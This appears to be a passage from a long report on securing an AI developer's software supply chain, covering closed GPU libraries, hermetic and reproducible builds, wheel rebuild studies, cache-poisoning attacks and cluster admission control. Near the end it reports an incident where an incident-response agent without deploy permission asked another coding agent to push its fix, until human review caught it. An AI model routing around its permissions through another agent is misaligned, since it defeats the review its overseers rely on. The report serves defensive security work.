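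Google strongly discourages binary libraries in third_party, warning that every one it has had there caused maintenance problems. If one breaks, its owners have to deal with it, and other teams won't hold back their own changes to protect it. Google also expects any binary in the tree to be recompilable on demand. NVIDIA's customers can't recompile cuDNN, so an AI developer that adopted Google's rules would need an exception for it.

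Fuchsia exempts precompiled dependencies from its one-version rule, and an AI developer would probably have to do the same. A new release of NVIDIA's libraries may need a newer driver, and the developer can't always update every machine in a large cluster at once, so for a while some jobs will need the old libraries and others the new ones.

Firms can still control which closed files they run and limit how much they depend on them:

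- They can download the files from the manufacturer once, record the hashes and supply all jobs from that copy. GPU libraries can run to hundreds of megabytes, so it makes sense to keep them on an internal server and put only the version and hash in the code tree. (For comparison, Chromium treats 20 megabytes as a significant addition to its tree.)
- They can give each library an owner and a metadata file, as they would for source code, so that somebody reads the manufacturer's security bulletins.
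- They can compile the open layers themselves, which leaves fewer files that they have to take on trust.
- A large customer can ask for the source under contract. Google's guidance notes that getting commercial code sometimes means negotiating a licence.
- They can use hardware with more open software. Most of AMD's ROCm, its counterpart to NVIDIA's GPU software, is open source, but moving a training system to other chips is a huge project, and few companies would do it for this reason alone.

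None of this would reveal a backdoor that the manufacturer's build process had added, because every customer would receive the same file with the same valid hash. The researcher's one compiled dependency is easier to deal with if its source is public, because her company can then discard the wheel, vendor the source and compile the file itself.

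## Building in isolation and checking builds by repeating them

When a company compiles a dependency itself, it no longer has to trust the maintainers' build machine, but it does have to trust its own. Besides the source code, a build normally uses whatever compiler and system libraries the machine has, and it may download extra files as it runs. An attacker who controls any of these can change the result without touching the source. A hermetic build limits what the build can use, and a reproducible build lets someone check the result by building it again.

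### A build can have one property without the other

SLSA's *Requirements* (version 0.1) lists hermetic and reproducible builds as separate requirements. A build is hermetic if every input is declared in advance and it runs without network access, but it is reproducible only if a second run gives an identical result.

Take arraykit, the numerical package that shardloader needs, and suppose it is the one compiled package among the researcher's 25. Her company could build it in several ways:

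| How the company builds arraykit | Hermetic? | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared source and compiler, no network, but the build writes the current time into the file | Yes | No, two builds a minute apart differ |
| Whatever compiler the machine has, with the same one on every machine | No | Yes, until someone updates a machine |
| Declared source and compiler, no network, and a fixed date in the file | Yes | Yes |
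| The newest compiler and libraries, downloaded during the build | No | Only until one of them changes |

The timestamp in the first row is harmless by itself, but it gives otherwise identical files completely different hashes. Simply comparing hashes therefore can't show whether two files differ only by a timestamp or because one is infected. The case in the second row is more dangerous than it looks, because all the builds would still match if an attacker had altered the compiler on every machine.

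*SoK*, a review of research on reproducible packages by Pohl, Novák and colleagues (2025), describes how testers usually check a build. They deliberately change conditions known to affect builds and check that the result stays the same, rather than just running the build twice on one computer.

### How Bazel builds one package

Google released Bazel in 2015 as an open-source version of Blaze, its internal build tool. Kuefler, in *Build Systems and Build Philosophy*, explains the central idea. Engineers state what they want to build and what it needs, and the tool decides how to build it. For the compiled part of arraykit, the build file might be:

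```
cc_library(
    name = "arraykit_core",
    srcs = ["sum.c", "sort.c"],
    hdrs = ["arraykit.h"],
    deps = ["//third_party/zlib"],
)
```

Bazel then works through these steps:

1. It reads the build files and lists everything arraykit needs, including whatever zlib needs.
2. It compares each file from outside the company's tree with a hash in a central list. If a hash differs, the build stops until an engineer updates the list, and that update needs approval like any other code change.
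3. It treats the compiler as a dependency. If the machine lacks the declared version, Bazel downloads it. If an engineer changes the version, Bazel recompiles everything that used the old one.
4. It runs each compilation in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains the declared files and has no network access. If sum.c refers to a file nobody declared, the compilation fails. Bazel throws away any file that the step writes without declaring it.
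5. It saves the result in a shared cache under a key calculated from the target (here arraykit_core) and a hash of its inputs. A colleague who builds the same version gets the stored file. If someone edits a line of sum.c, the key changes and Bazel compiles that part again.

With this arrangement, a malicious build step can't read the engineer's SSH keys or download a second program. It can still put malicious code in the library it builds, because it must be allowed to write that library.

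The cache makes the method practical for large codebases. Google has more than two billion lines of code, and even a simple program there often depends on tens of thousands of build targets. The cache also needs protection, because its key describes the inputs, not the stored file. An attacker who can write to the cache could store an infected library under the key for clean source, and everyone who built that source would receive it. A company should therefore let its build machines write to the cache but give laptops read-only access.

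### What 70 Bazel projects took from the host machine

Using Bazel doesn't guarantee a hermetic build. For *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (2024), Zheng, Adams and Hassan built 70 open-source projects on a Debian Linux server and recorded 150 million file operations. They counted a file as managed if it was in Bazel's folders or the project's. Where they could, they traced the other files to packages installed on the server.

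None of the 70 builds was completely hermetic. Across all the projects, the builds used these packages:

| | Managed by Bazel | Taken from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 8,832 | 1,760 |
| Tools that the build ran | 54 | 679 |

Bazel managed most of the projects' libraries but very few of their tools. Most of the tools that projects took directly from the host were general Linux utilities, such as tar and grep, that few engineers would think to declare. Projects also used language tools from the host, sometimes indirectly. In one project, Bazel managed CMake, but CMake ran the host's copy of make.

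Only about 0.4% of the files that the builds accessed leaked in from the host, but an attacker needs to compromise only one. Zheng and colleagues cite the XZ backdoor as a reason not to leave common utilities unmanaged.

The findings seem to conflict with Kuefler's description of a sandbox that contains only declared files. This is probably because Bazel's ordinary Linux sandbox hides undeclared project files but leaves system folders such as /usr readable, since so many tools are installed there. The study covers only public projects, and Google's internal builds may well be stricter.

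Default settings seem to matter more than engineers' intentions. Bazel's standard Python rules used the Python installed on the host, and 12 of the 13 projects that used those rules kept that setting. The Go rules downloaded a fixed version of Go, and 23 of 24 projects kept that setting. A company that wants hermetic builds should probably change the defaults for everyone instead of asking each team to do it.

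Containers help less than people might expect. Twenty of the projects installed some of the missing tools through a container or a build-service configuration, but 14 of those didn't specify versions, so they got whichever version was newest at the time.

### Fixing the Python and CUDA versions

The undeclared inputs that matter most for model code are usually the Python interpreter and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. A library compiled against one CUDA version may not load with another, and an engineer's workstation may have several installed.

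Google's machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and JAX use Bazel but override its default of using the host's Python. An engineer chooses a Python version with the HERMETIC_PYTHON_VERSION setting, and Bazel downloads that interpreter. Each supported version has its own lockfile, which lists the packages the build needs and their hashes.

Bazel handles CUDA in much the same way. HERMETIC_CUDA_VERSION and a matching cuDNN setting select the versions, and Bazel downloads NVIDIA's archives and checks their hashes. Two engineers with different CUDA installations therefore compile against the same files, and a build server doesn't need CUDA installed.

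This fixes the version of NVIDIA's code but doesn't make the code easier to inspect. It also doesn't fix the version of the GPU driver on the machine that later runs the program. An engineer can point the build at a local copy of CUDA, which is convenient for testing a new release but makes the build non-hermetic again.

### Rebuilding 12,180 Python releases

Even if the researcher's company builds arraykit itself, 24 of her packages still arrive as ready-made wheels. Someone can check a wheel by independently building the public source and comparing the result with the wheel. In July 2026, Dietrich and White reported how often this works for popular Python packages.

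They took up to five recent releases of each package, 12,180 in total, and set aside 1,731 that contained compiled parts. They then tried to rebuild the other 10,449 with two free tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. (White works at Oracle.) The work took about 24 days on one Apple computer.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0% of releases) | 5,908 (56.5% of releases) |
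| Confirmed to use the same Python source as the published wheel | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Byte-for-byte identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Same source, and equivalent once harmless differences were removed | 3,588 (60.2% of the 5,960) | 4,374 (78.9% of the 5,541) |

The percentages in the last row overstate the tools' success because they exclude every release that failed at an earlier stage. Of all 10,449 releases, Macaron confirmed 34% and OSS Rebuild 42%. At those rates, a company could clear about eight to ten of the researcher's 24 packages this way.

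A failed rebuild is very weak evidence that a package is unsafe. Macaron failed most often because it couldn't find the project's source repository, which accounted for 42% of its failures. OSS Rebuild failed on 343 releases because of differences in how a package's name was written, such as "Pygments" and "pygments".

Most of the differences in completed rebuilds were similarly trivial. A wheel records the name and version of the tool that built it, and lists the hashes of its other files. If the rebuild uses a slightly newer tool, one line changes, which changes an entry in the list and the hash of the whole wheel. A company that raised an alarm for every rebuild that wasn't identical would raise one for more than 80% of them, and its engineers would soon ignore the alarms.

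Dietrich and White therefore wrote a program, daleq4py, that removes certain differences before comparing two wheels. It ignores comments and layout in Python code, line endings, the folder that holds the licence, and the name of the build tool if that tool is on an approved list. It keeps the list of dependencies and only standardizes how each entry is written. Keeping the list matters because an attack can come in through a new dependency, as it did with Axios.

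The method relies on the rules being right. Dietrich and White checked them by careful review, not formal proof, so a mistake in a rule could hide a malicious change. The rules are also incomplete, so some wheels that daleq4py reports as different probably have only harmless differences.

### Why published wheels are hard to match

Python builds can be made almost fully reproducible. Pohl and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Benedetti and colleagues built packages several times under varied conditions. Only 12.2% of the Python packages came out identical every time, but 98% did after the researchers fixed the timestamps and changed how the packaging tool set file permissions.

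Benedetti and colleagues compared their own builds with each other, so they knew exactly how they had made each one. But someone checking a published wheel has to work out how the maintainer built it, possibly years ago on a laptop. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, call a package verifiable if an outsider can recover enough information about the original build to make an equivalent copy.

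The study tested 34,005 packages from four registries. Two of the study's own builds of the same package were byte-identical in at least 93% of cases on every registry. Matching the published file was much harder. For PyPI packages without signed provenance, the study completed a rebuild for 49% and verified 65% of those, or about 32% overall. That is close to Dietrich and White's result, although the samples and comparison rules differed.

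A single unrecorded version number can make a rebuild differ from the original. The maintainers of the Python package tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C. The source didn't specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C files. Solarin and colleagues investigated 134 packages in detail and traced 61% of the causes to unrecorded tool versions, files the release pipeline had generated, or changes it had made to the source.

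Solarin and colleagues reran the maintainers' own release pipelines for 105 Rust packages and 105 JavaScript packages, which improved the result for only one Rust package and four JavaScript packages. Recording the exact version of each build tool would probably help more, and it takes a maintainer almost no effort.

### The compiled packages left out

Dietrich and White set aside 1,731 releases that contain compiled code. These are only 14% of their sample, but such packages matter disproportionately to an AI developer. They include NumPy and PyTorch, which most training programs load, and almost any package fast enough to be useful on a GPU. The study therefore gives no rebuild rate for the software that works most directly with the model's weights.

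Solarin and colleagues did try rebuilding compiled packages. On PyPI, rebuilt compiled wheels matched the published ones far less often than pure-Python wheels did, because the result depends on the compiler, its settings and the platform. Rebuilding is therefore least reliable for compiled packages, which reviewers also find hardest to read.

A company can avoid part of this problem by compiling arraykit from source with its own fixed compiler instead of checking the published wheel. Its build then doesn't need to match the maintainers' file. It can run the same build on two separately managed machines and compare the results, which would expose tampering on one of them. But the maintainers may have tuned and tested their wheel carefully, so the company has to check that its own version is as fast and gives the same answers. A company can't do this with NVIDIA's closed libraries because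 it doesn't have their source code.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

In December 2024 an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into wheels of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package. According to Pohl and colleagues, the attacker poisoned a cache that the project's build used on GitHub Actions, and the published package contained functions that weren't in the source code on GitHub.

A build service can cache files from one run to speed up the next. In a cache-poisoning attack, an attacker puts a malicious file in the cache for a later run to use. In this case, the later run produced an official release. Even a complete review of the public source could have missed the miner.

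A rebuild would have had a good chance of exposing the miner. Anyone who built the same source on a clean machine, without the project's cache, would have got a wheel without the miner. Comparing that wheel with the published one would have revealed the added code, since daleq4py's rules don't remove differences of that kind. A hermetic release build might have prevented the attack, because a file left over from another run is an undeclared input.

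Comparing a wheel directly with the project's repository is less useful than rebuilding the wheel from source and comparing the two builds. Pohl and colleagues cite a study of 93,252 files from PyPI in which 65% differed from the linked source, usually because packaging had changed something. Rebuilding first removes many of these ordinary differences.

The check also has to finish before anyone installs the package. A company with a three-day cooldown could rebuild each new release during that time, then clear the packages that match and send any unexplained code to a reviewer.

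### When the source itself is malicious

An attacker could take over shardloader's repository, add a few lines that send passwords to a server, and publish a release in the normal way. Ten independent builders could then compile that source on clean machines and get identical wheels. The comparison would correctly pass, because the wheel matches the source. A hermetic build would also succeed, because the malicious file is a declared input.

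Rebuilding therefore complements source review. It confirms that the code people will run was built from the given source, which is of little use unless someone has reviewed that source.

Matching builds can also mislead if the builders share a compromised compiler, because it will make the same addition to every copy. Using different compilers reduces that risk but makes byte-identical results less likely. For Python packages, daleq4py eases this trade-off slightly by accepting wheels from different approved build tools.

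### How a build service produces provenance

Repeating a build takes a lot of resources, so many projects instead publish provenance, a record of how a file was built. During a build, the build service records who ran it, which process it followed and which source it started from. The service adds the hash of the finished file and signs the record with its own key. A user can check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the downloaded file.

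The value of that record depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* guidance, in the current version 1.2, defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Reveals changes made after the build |
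| L3 | The service also stops builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

The L3 rule about separating builds is aimed at attacks like the one on Ultralytics, in which one run left something behind for another.

None of the current SLSA levels requires a hermetic build. Version 0.1 required one at its highest level, SLSA 4, and also required the build to be reproducible unless the producer could justify an exception. Version 1.0 dropped that level, and SLSA's *Future directions* now lists pinned dependencies, hermetic builds and reproducible builds only as candidates for a possible L4. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly attribute the old rule to version 1.0.

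The change makes it easy to read too much into an L3 label. A build could download the newest version of every dependency each time it runs and still reach L3, as long as the build service isolated it from other builds and signed an accurate record. SLSA also rates each package separately from its dependencies, so shardloader could be at L3 while all 24 of its dependencies are at L0.

Dropping the requirement was probably sensible for a standard meant for wide adoption. If none of 70 Bazel projects had a fully hermetic build, very few ordinary projects could have reached a level that required one. But an AI developer that wants hermetic builds has to ask for them explicitly.

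Signed provenance also helps only a little with rebuilding. Solarin and colleagues verified a much larger share of PyPI packages with signed provenance than of those without it. When they repeated the test on the same packages, ignoring the provenance and finding the source by other means, the share they verified fell by only 3.6 percentage points. The remaining advantage over packages without provenance, about 40 points, came mostly from better habits at the projects that sign their releases.

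A rebuild can use the wrong source even when it follows the provenance record. For one release of freezegun, a Python testing library, the provenance named the commit that started the release pipeline, but the pipeline changed the version number before building. Macaron therefore produced version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2, a problem its developers have since fixed.

A company can produce provenance itself instead of waiting for maintainers to publish it. SLSA also allows a record from a later rebuild, so the researcher's company could rebuild shardloader on its own service and sign the result.

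### What isolation costs a research team

The researcher can add a package to her experiment in a few seconds with pip, but a strict Bazel build requires her to declare the package in a build file, make sure its dependencies have build files too, and build again. If she tries six libraries in an afternoon and keeps one, most of that work is wasted. Kuefler, who is enthusiastic about build systems, says that a developer working alone for a week or two on a couple of hundred lines of code needs only a compiler.

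The first build is slow because the cache is empty. PyTorch alone can take hours to compile on an ordinary machine. Later builds reuse most of the results, but a new compiler or CUDA version forces Bazel to recompile everything that used the old one. A product team might accept that twice a year, but a research group that tests each new CUDA release would face it much more often.

Some packages are also hard to build in isolation. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes build scripts that download files as they run, and programs that look for another program at a fixed path such as /usr/bin/git. In a sandbox the download fails and the path doesn't exist, so an engineer has to change the source or find a workaround. The paper also cites research by Alfadel and McIntosh on organizations that gave up Bazel because it was hard to learn and its dependency lists took too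 much work to maintain.

A reasonable compromise is to isolate the lower layers and leave the top one flexible. One team could build Python, PyTorch, arraykit and the other compiled packages hermetically and share the results with everyone. Researchers would run their own Python code, which needs no compiling, on top. The researcher would first test shardloader away from anything sensitive. She would write proper build files for it only if it was faster and other people's training runs were going to depend on it.

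### Build files written by AI

Much of the work in making a build hermetic is tedious trial and error, which coding agents are good at. Monis and colleagues tested an agent that writes recipes for Nix, a build system that, like Bazel, uses declared inputs and an isolated sandbox. The agent picks a template, runs the build, reads the error message, edits the recipe and tries again.

One tool, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, produced a recipe that built successfully for 95.3% of 466 packages, more than half of them in Python. The average cost was 14 cents a package. Another tool, which asked the same model for a recipe only once, with no chance to correct it, succeeded for 5.6%.

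Software that built successfully often didn't work. When the study's team checked 100 packages by hand, only 47% functioned correctly. Some of the mistakes were basic, such as packaging a library as an application. The team then let the model run each package in a virtual machine and revise the recipe, and 82% worked. This raised the average cost to 33 cents per package, so recipes for all 25 of the researcher's packages would cost about $8. The pass rate on automated checks taken from human-written recipes barely changed after the revisions, so those checks had missed most of the problem.

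The test is encouraging for ordinary packages, especially since stronger models are now available, but it offers little evidence about GPU software. It excluded packages that needed changes to their source and packages without a free licence, and it stopped builds after seven minutes. PyTorch with CUDA would have had trouble meeting at least the last two conditions.

The agent's handling of hashes is also a weak point. It starts without the correct hash for a download, so it enters a dummy value, as people who write Nix recipes also do. Nix rejects the file and reports the actual hash, which the agent copies into the recipe. If the first download was malicious, the recipe will pin the malicious file, just as a new lockfile would. A company can guard against this by comparing the hash with one from its own mirror, where the package has already passed review.

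AI can also help teams that don't want full isolation. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes agents that install a project's dependencies in a container, compile it, run its tests and save the working container. When people checked 100 of the accepted builds, only two were incomplete. The builds weren't hermetic, because the agents used the internet to find packages and solve errors. But the saved container doesn't change afterwards, which may be enough for an old experiment.

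Bloomberg gives the model a narrower task. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a project to replace old build files, in which the model reads each file and extracts facts such as the source files, libraries and compiler settings. Fixed templates then write the new build file. If a template contains a mistake, an engineer corrects it once and the correction applies to every project. As the models improved, Bloomberg let them make more of the changes but still used ordinary software to check the results.

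That division of labour suits hermetic builds well, because if an agent forgets to declare something that arraykit needs, the build will usually fail in the sandbox. An input that arraykit doesn't need, such as an extra package with a plausible name, won't make the build fail, so a person should still read the list of inputs before the company accepts the recipe.

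## Letting only approved code run on training clusters

Review, pinning and isolated builds protect a company only if people use them. Even if the researcher's company approves shardloader, puts it on the mirror and compiles arraykit in a sandbox, a colleague in a hurry could still copy an unreviewed package onto the training cluster and start a job with it. Malware can bypass these checks too. According to Woodbridge (2026), the malicious LiteLLM release also installed a backdoor on each machine in any cluster it could reach through Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and manages containers. Review and build systems could not have stopped this backdoor, because it did not pass through them.

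Admission control closes this route by making the cluster check each job before starting it.

### From submission to start

Kubernetes doesn't check where an image came from. Given an image's address, it downloads the image and runs it, according to Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, a post by engineers at the financial technology company. Companies have to add the check themselves. If the researcher submits a training job that uses shardloader, a thorough check would go like this:

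1. Her request names a container image, the command to run in it, and the account whose permissions the job will have.
2. Before starting anything, the cluster passes the request to an admission controller, a program that can accept or reject it.
3. The controller fetches the image's signature and confirms that it came from a key the company trusts.
4. It reads the signed build record, which gives the source repository, the commit, the branch and the build system, and compares these with the company's policy.
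5. It compares the outside packages in the image, with their hashes, against the list of approved ones.
6. The cluster runs the job, runs it and logs a violation, or refuses it.

Block describes a system that covers everything except the package list, and that list matters more for research code than for payments software. If the company has approved 24 of a researcher's packages but not arraykit 2.1, the refusal message should name arraykit 2.1 and link to the request form, because she would look for a workaround if it said only "policy violation".

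Small design choices can make the check ineffective. The request should identify the image by its hash, because someone could move a tag to another image between the check and the download. The package list should come from the build service, because researchers who write their own can leave something out. For step 4, SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis of a supply-chain attack, recommends a policy that requires the expected builder. A policy that accepts any valid build record would also accept one from an attacker's own account on a public build service.

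The company also has to decide what happens when the check can't be completed. Block refuses the job if the check doesn't finish within ten seconds. Its system caches the finding that an image is unsigned, but not failures caused by a network fault, so a retry can succeed. It also caches successful results, because one deployment can produce a burst of identical requests. A training job that starts on 1,000 machines at once would need the same caching.

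Even a working image check might have missed the LiteLLM backdoor. If the malware had started an ordinary approved image and supplied the harmful commands separately, the signature would have been valid. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes admission policies on its research clusters that instead limit each container's privileges and network access. Those limits could stop a backdoor that needs control of the host machine, whatever image it uses. The post doesn't mention a check on where the code came from, though OpenAI may well have one.

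### What Google's check verifies

Among companies that train large models, Google has published the fullest account of a system that lets only approved code run on its clusters. Borg, which manages those clusters, launches more than 4 billion containers a week (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). At about 6,600 a second, the decision to allow each one has to be automatic. Google (2019) presented its check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), as protection against insiders and against outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials.

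Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains the mechanism. Each job runs under a service identity, which determines the data it can read. Each service has a policy for the jobs that may use its identity, and by default the policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the image back to human-readable source, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The build used source that someone had submitted to a set place in Google's repository, which generally means that another engineer had reviewed it.
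- The job's configuration, including its command-line arguments, went through the same process.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, it receives a certificate, which it uses to prove its identity to other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. An engineer can't loosen the policy beforehand without review, because policy changes count as code changes.

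The policy depends on the identity, so different rules can apply to the same program in different places. Development jobs with no access to sensitive data run with fewer controls, and some services may turn BAB off. An AI developer could likewise let the researcher try shardloader on public data under loose rules and apply strict rules only when a job requests model weights.

BAB also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, in case a policy has changed or someone started a job in an emergency. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it. These checks help with cleanup but are too slow to stop malware that steals passwords in its first minute.

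Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) gives a weaker guarantee for outside code than for Google's own. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers made. BAB would stop a library that someone had added without importing it into the repository. But if an engineer imports a backdoored library in the normal way, its source is in the repository and its build is traceable, so BAB lets the job run.

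Google also makes an exception for iterative machine-learning code, the work an AI developer cares about most. It acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit this code and uses "alternative controls" instead, but doesn't explain what they are.

### Moving existing services onto the check

Google had an advantage in introducing Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), because most of its teams already shared one repository, one review process and one build system. It first sought volunteers among a handful of service owners who saw an immediate benefit. Once it had their help, it set up a team to manage the change and found someone in each product group to be responsible for it. BAB then became mandatory across the company.

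A company can also begin in audit mode, or dry run, in which the system logs the jobs it would have refused but lets them run. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google did this and found its operations staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the policy after a brief trial. It also writes policies for whole parts of the organization, so that new projects fall under them automatically. Lees and Chuvakin still recommend a dry run to companies just starting out. They recommend requiring a signature from the company's own build system next, and adding vulnerability scans and other checks later.

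Audit mode doesn't delay anyone, but on a busy research cluster it is unlikely to catch a malicious job. If the cluster starts 2,000 jobs a day and the policy flags 15% of them, nobody will read 300 entries a day, and the malicious job will look much like the other 299. A better plan would be to enforce the policy on new projects at once and give existing experiments a fixed date by which they have to comply.

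### Dependent, Anthropic's check on packages

Anthropic built its own system, Dependent, for a less uniform environment. It provides admission control for third-party packages on the company's training and inference clusters. Edher and Norman (2025) presented it at the security conference BSidesSF in their talk *Scalably Securing Third-party Dependencies in Large Codebases*. They argued that supply-chain attacks have become the most effective way into highly secured environments because every other way in has become harder. They wanted to control packages without halting research.

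Edher and Norman considered SLSA insufficient for restricting training clusters to approved code, partly because research infrastructure is so varied. SLSA works best when one build service makes everything. A research cluster may run wheels from PyPI, a colleague's Git branch, a hardware maker's container image and a recently compiled program, and many of these have no build record to check. A company that required a build record for everything would block a lot of harmless work.

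They also object that SLSA covers a package's provenance but not its content, citing the XZ backdoor, which a trusted maintainer planted.

Both objections seem right. They show that SLSA is incomplete, but not that a research company can do without it. A list of approved packages and their hashes can cover outside code. For anything the company builds itself, signed provenance is still the best evidence that the image came from reviewed source.

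The published summary of the talk doesn't specify whether Dependent reads a lockfile, inspects an image or watches which packages a program loads, or whether it refuses jobs or only logs them. The summary also doesn't cover overrides or what a researcher sees after a refusal. An AI-written review that accompanies it calls the system immature but the reasoning behind it sound. It is also unclear how Dependent developed later. Clinton doesn't mention it in his account of how Anthropic secures its software development. Socket describes how Anthropic approves packages, but not whether Dependent enforces those approvals.

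### What a refusal costs the researcher

As far as the published accounts allow, the two systems compare like this:

| | Binary Authorization for Borg | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A job's source, build record and configuration | Third-party packages, by a method the summary doesn't describe |
| Source that must be in the company's tree | By default, the source from which Google builds the job | Probably much less, since Anthropic designed it for mixed infrastructure |
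| If a job fails | The job doesn't start, unless someone uses the emergency override | Not described |
| Research code | Unspecified alternative controls for iterative machine-learning work | The main reason for building it |

Under Google's default policy, the researcher would have to import shardloader's source and get it reviewed before her job could start. Doing this for all the missing packages could take most of a week. A check based on package approvals could let her start within minutes if an automatic scan cleared everything, but the company would then know less about what it was running, because the scan may have looked only at prebuilt wheels.

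The company should check that a job's code is approved as soon as a researcher submits it, so that a rejection delays her by only a few minutes. If the cluster instead rejects the job at 3 a.m., after nine hours in the queue for accelerators, she loses the night. The company should check again when the job starts, because someone may have withdrawn an approval in between.

This check is harder to apply to long training runs, because they have to restart after hardware failures. Suppose a run has used 1,000 accelerators for three weeks, and a machine fails the day after the security team withdraws approval for a package the run uses. The check blocks the restart, and at $2 an hour per accelerator, the idle machines cost $2,000 an hour. If the package contains malware, the company should accept that cost and investigate. If it has an ordinary flaw that nobody outside the cluster can reach,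 a temporary exception makes more sense.

Researchers whose code is refused also need somewhere else to run it. OpenAI paused many of its research workloads in July 2026. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. When it moved work to the more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. A company that plans its restricted area in advance can avoid some of that delay.

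### Code that arrives after the check

An admission check examines a job before it starts, but the job can still bring in code later. The researcher's start command might be `pip install shardloader && python train.py`. The image doesn't contain shardloader, so its package list looks clean, but pip downloads all 25 packages once the job is running. BAB's default policy would at least require review of that command. Blocking the download is a firmer remedy. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, its research clusters deny outgoing connections except to approved destinations, though research sometimes needs exceptions.

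Shared storage is harder to block because it holds the training data. A researcher can copy a folder of packages next to the data and have her program import them. The cluster could block imports from data folders, but people also keep small scripts there, and many would complain.

Interactive sessions have the same weakness on a larger scale. The cluster approves the image in which the session starts, but the researcher can then run any code she types. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable state attackers. It would ban interactive coding in "weight enclaves", the isolated areas where programs can directly access the most sensitive models. All code there would have to pass testing and be signed. Code without full human review, including experiments that AI models write and run, would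 go to confined environments elsewhere on the company's isolated network.

The split protects the weights without restricting most experiments, but it would slow some researchers considerably. Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, needs direct access to the weights, so it would have to take place inside an enclave. A researcher used to trying 30 small analyses in an afternoon would have to get each one tested and signed. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would make it hard to get the weights out even with malicious code that had passed the check.

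An approved image can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. One approved in March still has a valid signature in December, by which time researchers may have found serious flaws in several of its packages. The company can make approvals expire, say after 90 days, and rebuild the images people still use. Frozen images for old experiments would need an exemption, limited to jobs that can't reach current weights or credentials.

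### Overrides that become routine

Every system of this kind needs an override, because the check can fail during an outage or block an urgent repair. With BAB, an engineer sets an emergency flag and gives a reason. BAB logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" setting in Google's commercial version, which adds an entry to the audit log so that an incident team can review the deployment later.

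These records help only if someone reads them. On a cluster that runs 2,000 jobs a day, reviewers would give two overrides a day proper attention. At 100 a day, people would be using the flag to avoid the approval queue, and an attacker with a stolen account could use it without standing out. Google describes its flag as a last resort but hasn't published how often engineers use it. That figure would make it much easier to judge how well BAB works in practice.

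A company can keep overrides rare by requiring a second person to approve each one and making it expire. OpenAI does both for access to sensitive resources such as model weights. Repeated overrides for the same package probably mean the approval process is too slow, and the company should fix that before it restricts overrides further.

Coding agents should not be able to use the override, either directly or through another agent. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could diagnose a bug but had no permission to deploy the fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review step caught the change. If the second agent had been able to set an emergency flag, the change might have skipped that review.

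## Package installs on laptops and by coding agents

The researcher has probably already run `pip install shardloader` on her laptop to see whether it was any faster before she asked for permission, and pip fetched all 25 packages. The cluster's admission check doesn't apply to her laptop. The mirror protects her only if someone has configured her installer to use it or blocked direct access to PyPI.

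A package that an engineer installs on her laptop runs with her own permissions. A job on a server usually has its own account with few permissions, but her laptop account gives access to most of what she works with, including source code, cloud storage and the cluster login. After the attack on TanStack in May 2026, Socket told developers who had installed a malicious version to replace their npm tokens first, then their GitHub, AWS, Vault (a program that stores passwords and keys) and Kubernetes credentials, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. An engineer at an AI developer could easily have all five on one machine.

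A malicious package can steal credentials before its installation finishes. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, reports findings by the security company Qualys on a campaign that compromised 639 versions of 323 JavaScript packages. The malware took cloud credentials during installation, so cancelling after its script had started was too late. Trent advises treating the whole machine as breached, because removing the package doesn't undo the theft.

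npm 12 blocks such scripts by default, but only on machines that have it, and attackers can put the malware elsewhere. The npm package indexed-btree, which had logged millions of downloads, carried its malicious loader in ordinary code that ran when a program used the package, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). Python users had a similar problem in October, when attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Version 1.107.0 ran a credential stealer at Python startup and could download and run more code, as reported in The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026).

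### The TanStack incident at OpenAI

The attack on TanStack began with a mistake in the project's GitHub settings, which let an outsider's proposed change run with some of the project's privileges. The attacker used this to plant files in the build cache. TanStack's release workflow later loaded those files, and the malicious code read a publishing token from the build machine's memory, according to *CVE-2026-45321*, a page by the security company Tenable. The attacker never had to edit the release workflow. Each of the 42 affected packages got two malicious versions, a few minutes apart.

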